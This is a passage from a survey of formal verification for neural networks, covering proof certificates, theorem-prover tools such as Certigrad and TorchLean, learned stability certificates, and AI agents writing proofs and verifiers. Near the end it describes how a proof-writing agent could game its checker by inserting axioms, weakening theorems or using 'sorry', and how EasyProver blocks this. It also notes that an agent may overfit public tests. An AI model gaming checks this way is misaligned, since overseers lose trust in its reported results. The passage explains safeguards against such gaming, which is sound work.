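Two preprints from December 2025 propose formats that store every weight as an exact fraction. One of them, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes checkers for two kinds of certificate. The first kind refutes a list of inequalities, as above. The second proves a new inequality from old ones, which is useful when the property holds with no margin. In the example network, the query y ≥ 2 has the solution (1, 1), so no certificate can refute it. But if the checker leaves the query out of the sum, the weights in the earlier table prove y ≤ 2 directly in each case.

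Gokavarapu also proves that any contradiction among inequalities in d variables can be shown using at most d + 1 of them. The first case of the example reaches this limit, with three variables (x1, x2 and ReLU(z2)) and four inequalities. For a large network, the limit can make each leaf much smaller, but it doesn't reduce the number of leaves.

These formats do not tolerate rounding errors. For example, the constraints 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 contradict each other, and the weights 1/3 and 1 prove it. If a solver outputs 0.333 instead of 1/3, the left side adds up to −0.001x instead of 0, and the checker must reject the certificate. Marabou's variant tolerates more rounding error because it uses the limits on x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the leftover term can change the result by at most 0.001, so the contradiction still holds. A verifier that computes in floating-point arithmetic would have to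 correct its weights before using the strict format.

The other preprint, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), proposes a verifier that would try fast approximations first, treat only selected ReLUs exactly, and attach a certificate to each closed case and each learned clause. The first preprint supports its format with theorems and small examples worked by hand, and Gokavarapu outlines how to test the verifier on competition benchmarks. Both are proposals, and neither gives evidence of how large the certificates would be or how long they would take to check on real networks.

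### The fastest verifiers

The leading GPU verifiers, which rely on bound propagation, still receive full credit in the competition for "holds" verdicts without proofs. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, most verifiers in 2025 produced no proofs. Later that year Isac and colleagues counted only a handful of attempts to produce them, and said their own proofs did not yet support bound-propagation methods. Some GPU verifier may have started producing proofs since then, but for now the leading tools' verdicts are best treated as uncertified.

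The mathematics is not the main obstacle, because a bound from CROWN is already a weighted sum of inequalities. The first row of the example's table is such a calculation. Each β is the weight of a split constraint. A verifier could save the α's and β's for every case, and a checker could repeat a single bounding pass with exact arithmetic or outward rounding. Researchers have begun to check CROWN bounds in the theorem prover Lean.

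The practical difficulties are considerable:

- The upper line for a ReLU depends on the limits of its input, and those limits need certificates too. ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs and therefore 600 such limits, which may change after every split.
- Saving the evidence for all the cases that a GPU bounds at once would take memory and time, and exact arithmetic can't use the same fast hardware operations.
- The proof must justify each cutting plane before using it in other cases.
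- Curved activation functions need a proof that each line really lies above or below the curve. Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou produces no proofs for such approximations.

In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), Singh, Sarita and colleagues designed a language for defining bounding methods and proving their rules sound. Checking a rule once can expose a wrong formula, but it doesn't produce a certificate for an individual result.

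Producing proofs still greatly reduces a verifier's speed and coverage. On the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems, the proof-producing version of Marabou proved at most 219 properties true, with 2.5 hours and 2 GB of memory for each problem. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties on what appears to be the same set, but it ran on far more powerful hardware and did not produce checkable proofs.

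## 2017 to 2026: networks and training code inside theorem provers

A certificate from Marabou covers one verdict about one network file. Researchers can also define the network, its arithmetic or the program that trains it in an interactive theorem prover, and prove theorems about those definitions. These proofs can cover what a verifier's certificate leaves out, such as the code that computes gradients, but they take much more human work.

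### Certigrad and the correctness of training code

Bugs in training code are hard to notice because training can go badly for many other reasons, such as noisy data or a poor choice of model. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, mention a model whose loss kept diverging during training in Theano, a machine learning library. The developers eventually agreed that a programming error was the most likely cause, but they hadn't found the error.

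Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its gradient code correct. One of their small examples shows how a proof exposes a bug. The softplus function is log(1 + e^x), and a programmer enters 1/(1 + e^x) as its derivative. Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the correctness claim to

1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

This is false, so the proof can't be completed. The right side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the bug. A test at x = 0 would have missed it, because both formulas give 1/2 there.

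Certigrad trains models that make random choices as they run, so the gradients it computes are random too. Its main theorem is that they are right on average:

average of the computed gradient = gradient of the average loss

While proving this, Selsam and colleagues found two programming errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results. They also found that the theorem was missing conditions, such as the requirement that every node in the computation have a unique name.

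They assumed the standard properties of real numbers and integrals as axioms instead of proving them. This is risky, since the axiom x/x = 1 without the condition x ≠ 0 is enough to prove 0 = 1. Their first set of axioms left out such conditions to save effort. When they added the conditions, they had to add two hypotheses to the theorem but didn't have to change the code.

The theorem is about exact real numbers. To run Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues replaced these with floating-point numbers and used Eigen, an ordinary library, for matrix operations. Neither step was proved correct. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and recreate data, with two layers in each half, on handwritten digits. Certigrad reduced the loss as quickly as Google's TensorFlow did on the same model, and each pass through the data took 7% longer.

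*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) and *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) take a similar approach in Isabelle, another theorem prover. They use Isabelle to define functions for training and to generate runnable code from them in languages such as OCaml. The generated code also uses floating-point numbers in place of real numbers.

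A network trained by correct code can still violate a requirement that the loss doesn't measure. Suppose the example network is trained only on the input (0.5, 0), for which the correct output is 1. The network already gives 1 there, so the squared error and its gradient are both 0, and training changes nothing. If the network must also satisfy y ≤ 0.5 whenever x1 ≤ 0, it fails, because the input (0, 1) gives 1.

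### A network as a definition

To prove something about the trained network, one can define the network itself in the prover. In Lean, the example network and the claim that y never exceeds 2 look like this:

```
noncomputable def y (x1 x2 : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  max 0 (x1 + x2) + max 0 (x1 - x2)

theorem y_le_two (x1 x2 : ℝ) (h1 : |x1| ≤ 1) (h2 : |x2| ≤ 1) :
  y x1 x2 ≤ 2
```

A proof can consider the four phase patterns separately and prove each one with linear arithmetic. Unlike a VNN-LIB file, this statement contains the network itself. The word "noncomputable" is needed because Lean can reason about exact real numbers but can't run a program on them.

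According to George and colleagues, Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing networks into Isabelle and proving safety or correctness properties of them. Brucker and Stell's paper covers feed-forward classifiers. In a proof by cases, the number of cases grows exponentially in a prover just as it does in a verifier, and the prover is usually slower, so I expect direct proofs of this kind to remain limited to small networks.

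### A verified robustness certifier

Another option is to prove a program correct once and then run it on many networks. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a method by Leino and colleagues that is simple enough to verify.

The method uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose the top label's lead over another label changes by at most L per unit of distance the input moves, where L can differ for each pair of labels. If the input moves by at most ε, the lead changes by at most εL. The top label is therefore robust if its lead over every other label is greater than εL for that pair.

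Treat the two ReLU outputs of the example network as the scores of labels A and B. The first layer stretches distances by a factor of √2, the ReLUs never increase them, and subtracting one score from the other contributes another factor of √2, so L = 2. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the scores are 1 and 0, so label A is safe against every change smaller than 0.5. No method could prove a larger bound, because the scores are equal at (0.5, 0). In deeper networks the product of these factors can be far too large, so Leino and colleagues train their networks to keep it small.

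Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the original certifier that an attacker could exploit:

- **Small weights.** They took an ordinary digit classifier, repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel out, but the certifier computed a much smaller L. It then reported that the network was both right and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, for changes of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
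- **Tied scores.** The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, for every ε, although the slightest change can decide such a tie.
- **Rounding.** For networks with very tiny weights, floating-point arithmetic gave L = 0, which would make every lead look safe.

The distance of 1.58 is the Euclidean distance between two images. If all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by about 0.056.

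Leino and colleagues estimated the stretching factors by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certifier guarantees more robustness than the true value justifies.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs about the code that runs. The certifier uses exact fractions and a slower method that always gives a valid upper bound. It computes the bounds once per network, and then certifying each output takes only a few comparisons. They applied it to fully connected ReLU classifiers for digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

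They note that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which makes verifying α,β-CROWN in the same way unattractive. Some floating-point issues also remain because a deployed network rounds its scores.

### The executed model and the analysed model

Most people train a network in PyTorch, export it to an ONNX file and give that file to a verifier. The proof is then about the exported network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is no translation from ONNX back to the original program, yet most publications assume that the guarantee also holds for that program.

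The two can differ in several ways. Some export tools record the operations of a single run, so if the program contains an if-statement, the file may include only the branch that run took. Later, the software that runs the network may merge layers to save time.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. Another study found a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition pipeline, including the camera. Neither figure isolates the effect of exporting a fixed network.

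Ordinary mistakes can also change the network without causing an error message. A program may add biases along the wrong dimension of a table, or a faulty mask in a language model may let later words influence the prediction of earlier ones. A robustness proof for the resulting network can still be valid, but it is about a function the developer did not intend.

### TorchLean's single graph

George and colleagues built TorchLean to close this gap. It lets people write and train networks in Lean in a style like PyTorch's. Lean translates the program into a computation graph. Each node in the graph is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and each edge carries a table of numbers. The dimensions of each table are part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines tables of incompatible sizes.

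Execution, differentiation and verification all use this graph, with different kinds of numbers. For the example network, the four main interpretations give:

| Interpretation | Input | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | (0.5, −1) | 1.5 | Theorems |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | (0.5, −1) | 1.5 (other inputs may need rounding) | Running the network |
| Intervals | x1 and x2 from −1 to 1 | 0 to 4 | Quick bounds |
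| Affine (linear) bounds | x1 and x2 from −1 to 1 | y ≤ x1 + 2 | Tighter bounds |

If the bounding rule for each operation is sound, the bounds for the whole graph are sound. The proof goes through the nodes in order, showing that each node's output lies within its bounds if its inputs lie within theirs. George and colleagues have proved the rules sound for some operations.

The 32-bit interpretation defines floating-point arithmetic bit by bit in Lean. Its basic operations provably return the exact result, rounded, as long as no number becomes too large to represent. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are much faster, but Lean can't prove anything about them without extra assumptions.

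George and colleagues also proved that the translation from program to graph preserves the result, but only for a restricted class of programs. The graph can't contain a loop or a branch that depends on the data. A network that reads a sequence, for instance, must have a fixed length so that Lean can unroll it.

### A theorem about backpropagation

Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the graph. For the example network at (0.5, 0), where both ReLUs are active, it does the following:

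1. Assign 1 to the output y.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, pass 1 to each of them.
3. Both ReLUs are active, so pass 1 on to z1 and z2.
4. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, x1 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 receives 1 − 1 = 0.

The gradient is (2, 0), which is correct because y equals 2x1 in this region. Step 4 adds the contributions because x1 affects the output through two paths.

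TorchLean proves that this procedure gives the exact derivative for every graph built from operations with correct local rules. The proof first shows that two ways of calculating the change in output always agree. For example, if the input changes by (0.1, 0.3), carrying the change forward through the graph gives a change of 0.2 in y, and multiplying the input change by the gradient also gives 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.2. The proof then connects this identity to the definition of a derivative in mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Certigrad had to assume much of its calculus, while TorchLean can build on mathlib's proofs.

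The local rules for linear layers, convolutions and softmax hold everywhere. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, so the theorem requires that no ReLU input be exactly 0. It doesn't apply to the example network at (1, 1), where z2 is 0. The program still returns a value there, as PyTorch does, but that value isn't proven to be a derivative. Pooling layers and complete GPT-style networks aren't covered yet.

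### TorchLean's experiments

TorchLean can also check bounds computed by an external program such as α,β-CROWN. The program supplies the limits of each ReLU's input, the linear bounds at each node, the slopes α and, if it has split on any ReLUs, their phases. A checker in Lean repeats each step on the graph and accepts the bounds only if they match. George and colleagues have not yet rebuilt the full optimisation and branch-and-bound search in Lean.

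They tested TorchLean on 30 problems in the competition's format, with fully connected networks for handwritten digits:

| Method | Where it ran | Properties shown to hold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | External, CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | External, GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

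The paper describes the first three rows as verified in Lean, but the six results depend on Lean's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which Lean can't reason about. A Python script also converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files before Lean read them, so imported networks still have part of the export gap. The external results would count as TorchLean proofs only if they passed the Lean checker.

A second test used a digit classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of them with ε = 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. Without ReLUs there are no cases to split, so these results are weak evidence of how the checker would perform on harder networks.

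The third experiment shows how much exact control over rounding slows computation. George and colleagues ran a small search for inputs that violate a neural controller's stability condition, with a network of width 100, ten candidate inputs and one search step. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python. In TorchLean, which does arithmetic bit by bit, it took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

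TorchLean can also run image classifiers, small GPT-style models and diffusion models. These runs show that the interface covers modern networks, but they are not proofs about the trained models.

### What TorchLean's users still have to trust

George and colleagues are unusually explicit about where their guarantees end:

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation over real numbers | Proved for supported operations |
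| Translation from program to graph | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
| Interval and CROWN rules | Proved for some operations |
| Bounds from external verifiers | Untrusted until the Lean checker accepts them |
| Lean's built-in floating-point numbers | Trusted |
| Agreement between the processor and the 32-bit definition | Trusted |
| External libraries that bound functions such as exponentials | Trusted |
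| CUDA kernels and NVIDIA's matrix libraries | Trusted |

CUDA kernels are programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. They are unrelated to the kernel of a theorem prover, which is the small core that checks proofs. Lean doesn't inspect the CUDA code and has only a specification of the mathematical operation each CUDA kernel is supposed to compute, so tests have to establish whether the kernel computes it. Some CUDA kernels add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the same input may give slightly different results.

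FlashAttention is a fast way to compute the attention step in transformers. Lean can prove that the formula behind it equals ordinary attention, but that proof doesn't cover the GPU program that implements the formula.

### From the network to the whole system

A network that controls a machine is safe only if the machine behaves safely. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the proof into two parts:

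- The network N satisfies a property ψ.
- With any controller that satisfies ψ, the whole system is safe.

A verifier handles the first part. People prove the second in a theorem prover, where the network's weights no longer matter.

Their running example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the car's velocity and the wind are added to its position. A sensor then measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new and the previous reading and returns a correction to the velocity. Its property ψ is:

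if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then |correction + 2 · new reading − previous reading| < 1.25

The system proof shows why this is enough. Substituting the property into the equations of motion makes the old position, velocity and wind cancel. The next position then depends on only four terms:

| Term | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|
| Change in the wind | 1 |
| The quantity that ψ limits | less than 1.25 |
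| Error of the previous reading | 0.25 |
| Twice the error of the new reading | 0.5 |

The next position is therefore less than 3 units from the centre, and the next reading is less than 3.25. This meets the precondition of ψ again, so the argument repeats for every later step. If a car starts with no wind or sideways motion in the middle of a road that extends 3 units to each side, it never leaves the road.

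Automated tools such as CORA can analyse a network and its surroundings together, but their guarantees usually cover only a limited time, while the separate proof covers unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues had already obtained guarantees for unlimited time, but they joined the two parts on paper, so no program checked that both used the same ψ.

Vehicle, a language for writing specifications, provides this connection. The user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into a loss for training, queries for Marabou and a definition for a theorem prover. It originally supported only Agda. Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four provers. In Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time, using differential equations to model the device in continuous time. They believe this is the first such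 result in a general-purpose prover.

### Physical quantities and input vectors

The car's property is about distances and velocities, but a network works on plain numbers that developers have usually rescaled. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference the embedding gap. They divide the argument into three steps instead of two:

1. The network satisfies a property of its input and output vectors.
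2. The network together with the conversions before and after it satisfies a property in physical quantities.
3. The program that uses this combination is safe.

Suppose the car's network takes each reading divided by 4, and the software multiplies its output by 4. The limit of 3.25 on the readings becomes 0.8125, and the limit of 1.25 becomes 0.3125. If someone converts only the first limit, the verifier may prove a property that allows an error of 5 units on the road. The four terms then add up to 6.75 instead of 3, and the car may leave the road even though the proof is correct. In Vehicle, the conversions are part of the specification, so the compiler can generate the right limits.

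Values that aren't numbers have to be encoded as numbers, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A query can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but each requirement like this gives the verifier more cases to check, so users often allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample may use a value like 0.97, which has no meaning.

### Verification as a programming-language problem

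Errors like the forgotten conversion arise between tools, and faster verifiers don't prevent them. This is the main reason Cordeiro and colleagues regard neural network verification as a programming-language problem. They add that low-level queries are hard to review. A robustness property that can be written in one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB.

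In a comparison of existing tools on five features, none had all five in early 2025. Vehicle offered, at least in part, specifications with a precise meaning, support for the embedding gap, and training from the specification. Marabou offered the other two, which were proof certificates and support for the gap between the analysed and the executed network. α,β-CROWN offered none of the five.

Their ideal is a single language for training, specification and proof, with types precise enough to express properties of the data. A program that needs real numbers could not then use floating-point numbers by accident, because the required proof would fail. The guarantee would cover fast numerical libraries only if they had proofs too. TorchLean comes closest to this ideal, but its 32-bit arithmetic is slow and its GPU programs are unverified, which shows how difficult it is to verify fast numerical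 code.

Cordeiro and colleagues think it is more realistic in the short term to keep the existing tools and connect them through precisely specified interfaces, as Vehicle does. In their comparison, Vehicle lacked proof certificates, so if the verifier wrongly reported that a property holds, the system proof could be wrong even though the rest of it was machine-checked. Marabou can already produce certificates for some networks, so this gap is one of the easier ones to close.

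## 2019 to 2026: machine learning in the service of automated reasoning

In 2018 Leofante and colleagues suggested that learning could also support verification. Researchers have since used learning to guide a verifier's search, to find functions that prove a system safe, to write proofs, and to write verifiers. In all four uses the learned model's output may be wrong, so the reliability of the result depends on what checks that output.

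### Choosing which ReLU to split

Branch and bound leaves one decision open, which is the ReLU to split next. To see how much this matters, add a third input x3 between −1 and 1 to the example network, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.1 · ReLU(x3)

The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3.1, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting. Splitting on the first ReLU and then, where necessary, on the second proves the property in three cases, each with a bound of at most 2.1. Splitting on the third ReLU first gives bounds of 3 and 3.1, and each half still needs the same three cases, for a total of six. With ten such unimportant ReLUs, each with a weight of 0.01, a verifier that split on all of them first would need 3 × 2^10 = 3,072 cases.

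The bad order wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The two phases of any ReLU the verifier picks cover every input, and the verifier still has to bound y in every case. A learned model can therefore make this choice without becoming part of the trusted base. The model would have to be trusted if it could declare a case safe and the verifier then skipped that case.

One reliable way to choose is strong branching, which tries every possible split, computes the resulting bounds and keeps the best split. In the example, splitting on the first ReLU lowers the bound to 2.1 in one of the two cases, while splitting on the third lowers neither bound below 3. But with 300 undecided ReLUs, strong branching computes 600 bounds to choose one split.

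Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching with less computation. The graph it took as input was the network to be verified. On several convolutional networks, the learned rule roughly halved both the number of cases and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. It also worked on harder properties and larger networks than those in its training data.

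Halving the number of cases is useful but modest when that number grows exponentially, because in a search where every branch is 20 splits deep, it is equivalent to removing one level. Better bounds can remove many levels, which may explain why work on the leading verifiers has focused more on them. None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition mentions a trained model for choosing splits. ACT's search does draw on Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used, to decide which open cases to explore first. That order helps mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof has to close every case anyway. Ladner and colleagues also list a paper by the NeuralSAT team, *Verifying Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, accepted for NeurIPS 2026.

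### Learning a function that proves stability

A learned network can also be the main part of a proof. Suppose a controlled system has a state (a, b), and each step moves it to (1.5b, 0.5a). Two steps multiply both numbers by 0.75, so the system settles at (0, 0). A single step can still move it farther away, as from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0), so distance from (0, 0) isn't enough to prove stability.

A Lyapunov function is a kind of artificial energy that is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the system is stable. Nobody knows how to write one down for complicated systems, so researchers train a network to represent it and use a verifier to check that it meets these conditions.

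In the example, a small ReLU network can compute V = |a| + c|b|, because |a| equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Training has to find only the number c:

| Round | Proposed c | Counterexample | V before the step | V after the step | New limit on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.25 | below 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | none | – | – | – |

In each round, the learner proposes a function V and the verifier searches for a state at which V does not decrease. The learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. In the third round, the verifier finds no such state, and V decreases by at least 12.5% at every step. This loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis, is one of the training methods in Li and colleagues' tutorial. Another, like certified training, uses the verifier's bounds directly as a training loss. Neither method guarantees that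 the loop will end, because the network may be unable to represent a suitable function.

The exact condition needs some care. At the target itself V is 0 before and after the step, so it can't fall, and a verifier would always report that point as a counterexample. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. In one of their programs, V must satisfy

V(next state) < 0.9 · V(state) + 0.000001

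for every state with both coordinates between −2 and 2. This proves that V eventually falls to about 0.00001 or less, as long as the state remains in the region, but it doesn't prove that the state reaches the target exactly.

Passing the test above doesn't guarantee that the state stays in the region. The function with c = 1.75 passes, yet the allowed state (0, 2) moves to (3, 0), which is outside the region the verifier checked. The set V ≤ 2 is a safe starting set. It lies entirely inside the region, and the state can't leave it because V never rises.

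A related function, called a barrier function, proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may take it from 0 or below to a positive value. In the example, V − 2 is a barrier function if the system starts with V ≤ 2 and every unsafe state has V > 2.

A ranking function proves that a program terminates because it never goes below 0 and falls by at least 1 each time the program repeats a loop. Consider a loop that subtracts 1 from two whole numbers m and n for as long as either is positive. This loop has no linear ranking function. Since n can be arbitrarily negative while m is positive, a linear function is bounded from below only if the coefficient of n is not positive. The same holds for the coefficient of m, but if neither coefficient is positive, the function doesn't fall when m and n do. ReLU(m)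 + ReLU(n) works. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2022), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, trained networks on recorded runs of programs to find such functions and used a solver to check that they were valid for all runs. They report proofs for programs that the leading termination tools could not handle.

### A controller that nobody may change

Many of these methods train the controller together with the Lyapunov function, which makes the proof easier to find. A regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor can't do this. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* by looking for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it is safe.

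α,β-CROWN can check a candidate set if it is a box, by proving that every state in the box moves to another state in the box. But the right set is rarely a box. In the example above, the square in which a and b both lie between −1 and 1 fails, because (0, 1) moves to (1.5, 0). If a is measured in units of 1.75, the corresponding square works, since the new coordinates are never more than 0.875 after a step.

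Song and colleagues generalise this change of units. They train an invertible network to transform the state space so that a fixed box appears invariant, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it is. Running the network backwards turns the box into a curved set in the original coordinates.

This method found proven sets for all 45 test systems, and the baseline found none. The comparison is weak evidence about the baseline, however, because Song and colleagues adapted the baseline from a method designed to adjust the controller. The 45 successes are stronger evidence, because they show that the search can find suitable sets for these systems. A set is useful for certification, though, only if it also avoids the unsafe states and includes the states from which the system will actually start.

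A learned Lyapunov function or invariant set is a certificate, but checking it takes a lot of computation because it requires a full verifier. Marabou's proof checker, by comparison, only has to add up inequalities and confirm that the cases are complete. If α,β-CROWN has a bug, a set it reports as invariant may not be. A verifier that emits proofs could guard against such errors for the systems it supports.

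### From Proverbot9001 to coding agents

People usually build proofs in an interactive theorem prover with tactics, which are commands that replace a goal with simpler goals. A proof that the original example network never outputs more than 2, for instance, can use one tactic to split on whether x1 + x2 is negative and another to finish a case by linear arithmetic. Choosing the next tactic is like choosing the next ReLU to split on, because a bad choice wastes time but the prover rejects any step that doesn't follow.

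Sanchez-Stern and colleagues introduced Proverbot9001 in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) and trained it on proofs from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. At each step of a proof, it predicted likely tactics and tried them in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq, going back to try another if an attempt failed. Together with conventional solvers, it proved 28% of the theorems in its CompCert test set. Without those solvers, it proved about four times as many theorems as the best earlier learned system for Coq.

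By 2026 language models were writing whole proof developments. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The tasks differ, since a port can follow an existing design and proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a project without this advantage. Verifying a part of the programming language Move that checks how programs use memory took 27 working days with AI help. The same work without AI was estimated to take five to six months, but nobody tested this.

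AI agents write proofs of correctness for Rust code in SymCrypt, a Microsoft cryptographic library used in production. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to one. Few teams could write that much by hand. The proofs are about the translated program, so users still have to trust the translation and the Rust compiler.

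An agent rewarded for finished proofs may look for ways around the checker. In Lean, it could add the desired result as an axiom, replace the theorem with an easier one, or write "sorry", a placeholder that lets a file compile with a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, a prover that blocks all three. It freezes the statement, and a separate program rejects any file that contains "sorry" or an unapproved axiom. These checks matter because Lean's kernel confirms only that a proof fits its statement and axioms, not that the statement is the one the user originally wanted.

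### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had proved security properties of code that implements the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The result concerns cryptographic software, so it is not evidence that agents can prove properties of trained neural networks.

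Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the following division of work:

1. Agents defined in Lean how the instructions, registers and memory of a 64-bit Arm processor behave.
2. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement.
3. Agents based on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million with the program's machine instructions.
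4. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for human review.

AlphaProof Code's proofs are about the compiled program, the form that a processor runs, so an ordinary compiler can be used without being trusted. CompCert instead verifies the compiler itself, which makes the translation from source code to machine instructions reliable. Proofs about compiled programs require a formal model of the processor, and if the model describes an instruction wrongly, they may not hold for the real processor.

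This model is part of what people still have to trust. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof. People can review 26,000 lines, though it is hard work, and Lean checks the proofs. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic operations meet their stated contracts.

Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete, but UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* says it covers individual parts of the protocol, not the whole mobile app. Libnanews names two of these parts, the procedure that sets up a connection and the procedure that keeps changing the encryption keys. The narrower description fits the stated assumptions better.

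DeepMind says the work took four weeks and would historically have taken a team of experts years. However, the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost, so it is unclear who else could afford such a project. A separate project by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO aims to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

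This approach is not limited to cryptography. The programs that run neural networks, including the GPU routines that TorchLean's users have to trust, are also ordinary code, and agents might be able to verify some of them against a precise definition of each operation. Proving that a trained network satisfies a property is a different problem, because the proof may need an exponential number of cases whether a person or an agent writes it.

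### Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University spent two months writing a verifier, Vibecheck, with the AI coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the 2026 competition. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI agent, often without reading all the code.

Vibecheck mostly combines known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN. Its developers describe its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". Vibecheck is therefore mainly an engineering achievement, since each method comes from a different line of research and a competitive tool needs fast and correct versions of all of them.

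The result also doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. Bak helps organise the competition and developed nnenum, an earlier verifier. He and Wehbe knew which methods to ask for and what correct results should look like. They also had an unusually good set of tests, because past competitions provide thousands of problems with results from several independent tools.

Vibecheck has no recorded errors in the regular track, including the two benchmarks with known answers, while nnenum, which predates coding agents, has 58 incorrect or unsupported results. This is good evidence that Vibecheck is at least as reliable as its competitors, but few of its 1,947 "holds" verdicts could be checked against a known answer. An agent that can run public tests many times may also produce code that works better on those tests than on new problems.

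A proof that a sound checker accepts is valid whether an expert, a language model or a random search produced it. DeepMind's researchers could therefore let agents write 6.5 million lines of proof without having people check most of them. Vibecheck has no such protection, so its users have to trust the search, the bounds and the arithmetic in code that its own developers may not know in detail. The same doubt applies to verifiers that people wrote, as the bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN showed, although a developer who wrote a bounding rule can at least explain why it should be sound.

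Proof output would therefore help Vibecheck more than it would help most other tools. The agent could rewrite the solver every week, and users would only need to keep the same small checker. An error in the new version could then cause a rejected proof or a missing answer, but not a false guarantee.

### Writing the specification

A checker can't determine whether the proved statement is the one people need. Suppose an agent must specify that the example network's output is at most 2.5, but mistakenly requires x1 to be both at most 1 and at least 2. No input meets this precondition, so the property holds for every network, and its short, correct proof gives no information about the example network's output.

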